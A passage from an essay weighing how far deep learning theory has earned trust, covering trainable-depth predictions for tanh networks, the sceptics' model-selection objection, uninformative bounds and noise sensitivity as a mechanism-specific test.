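Optimists about theory can point to predictions that could have failed. Schoenholz and colleagues derived a depth limit for training tanh networks from random weights alone, without having to describe the trained weights, and their experiments agreed with it. Caesar's correction for networks of finite width is the kind one expects in a maturing science. Solvable models also help separate causes. Without exact maps for sign and ReLU, it would be much harder to tell whether random sign networks are so sensitive because of their depth or because of the jump in the sign function.

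The sceptics' best argument is that theorists know the phenomenon before they choose a model. They can choose from many solvable models, so someone was almost bound to find a fragile one. If so, the claim in the example above that small differences can grow through layers should have had a prior probability of perhaps 95% instead of 50%, and the proof would have raised the probability of $A$ only from 15% to 16%. The objection is weaker against Jonasson and colleagues than against work that reports only fragile models, because their paper also reports stable architectures.

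Sceptics can also point to recent theorems. The bound that Araya and colleagues proved for spiking networks is almost certainly uninformative at the size of the networks they trained. If the theorem of Kövér and colleagues held at moderate lengths, it would rule out a function that transformers learn reliably. A theory's predictions can be correct for the wrong reason, as when geometric theorems made correct predictions for the high-resolution images that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested, although the images did not satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

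The last example shows why it is not enough for a theorem and an experiment to reach the same conclusion. Better evidence comes from measuring a quantity that would differ if the proposed mechanism were absent. The theory of trainable depth predicted such a quantity, and measurements on plain networks matched the prediction. Noise sensitivity, the rate at which small random changes to the input alter the label, is another such quantity, and it is close to zero in trained image classifiers.
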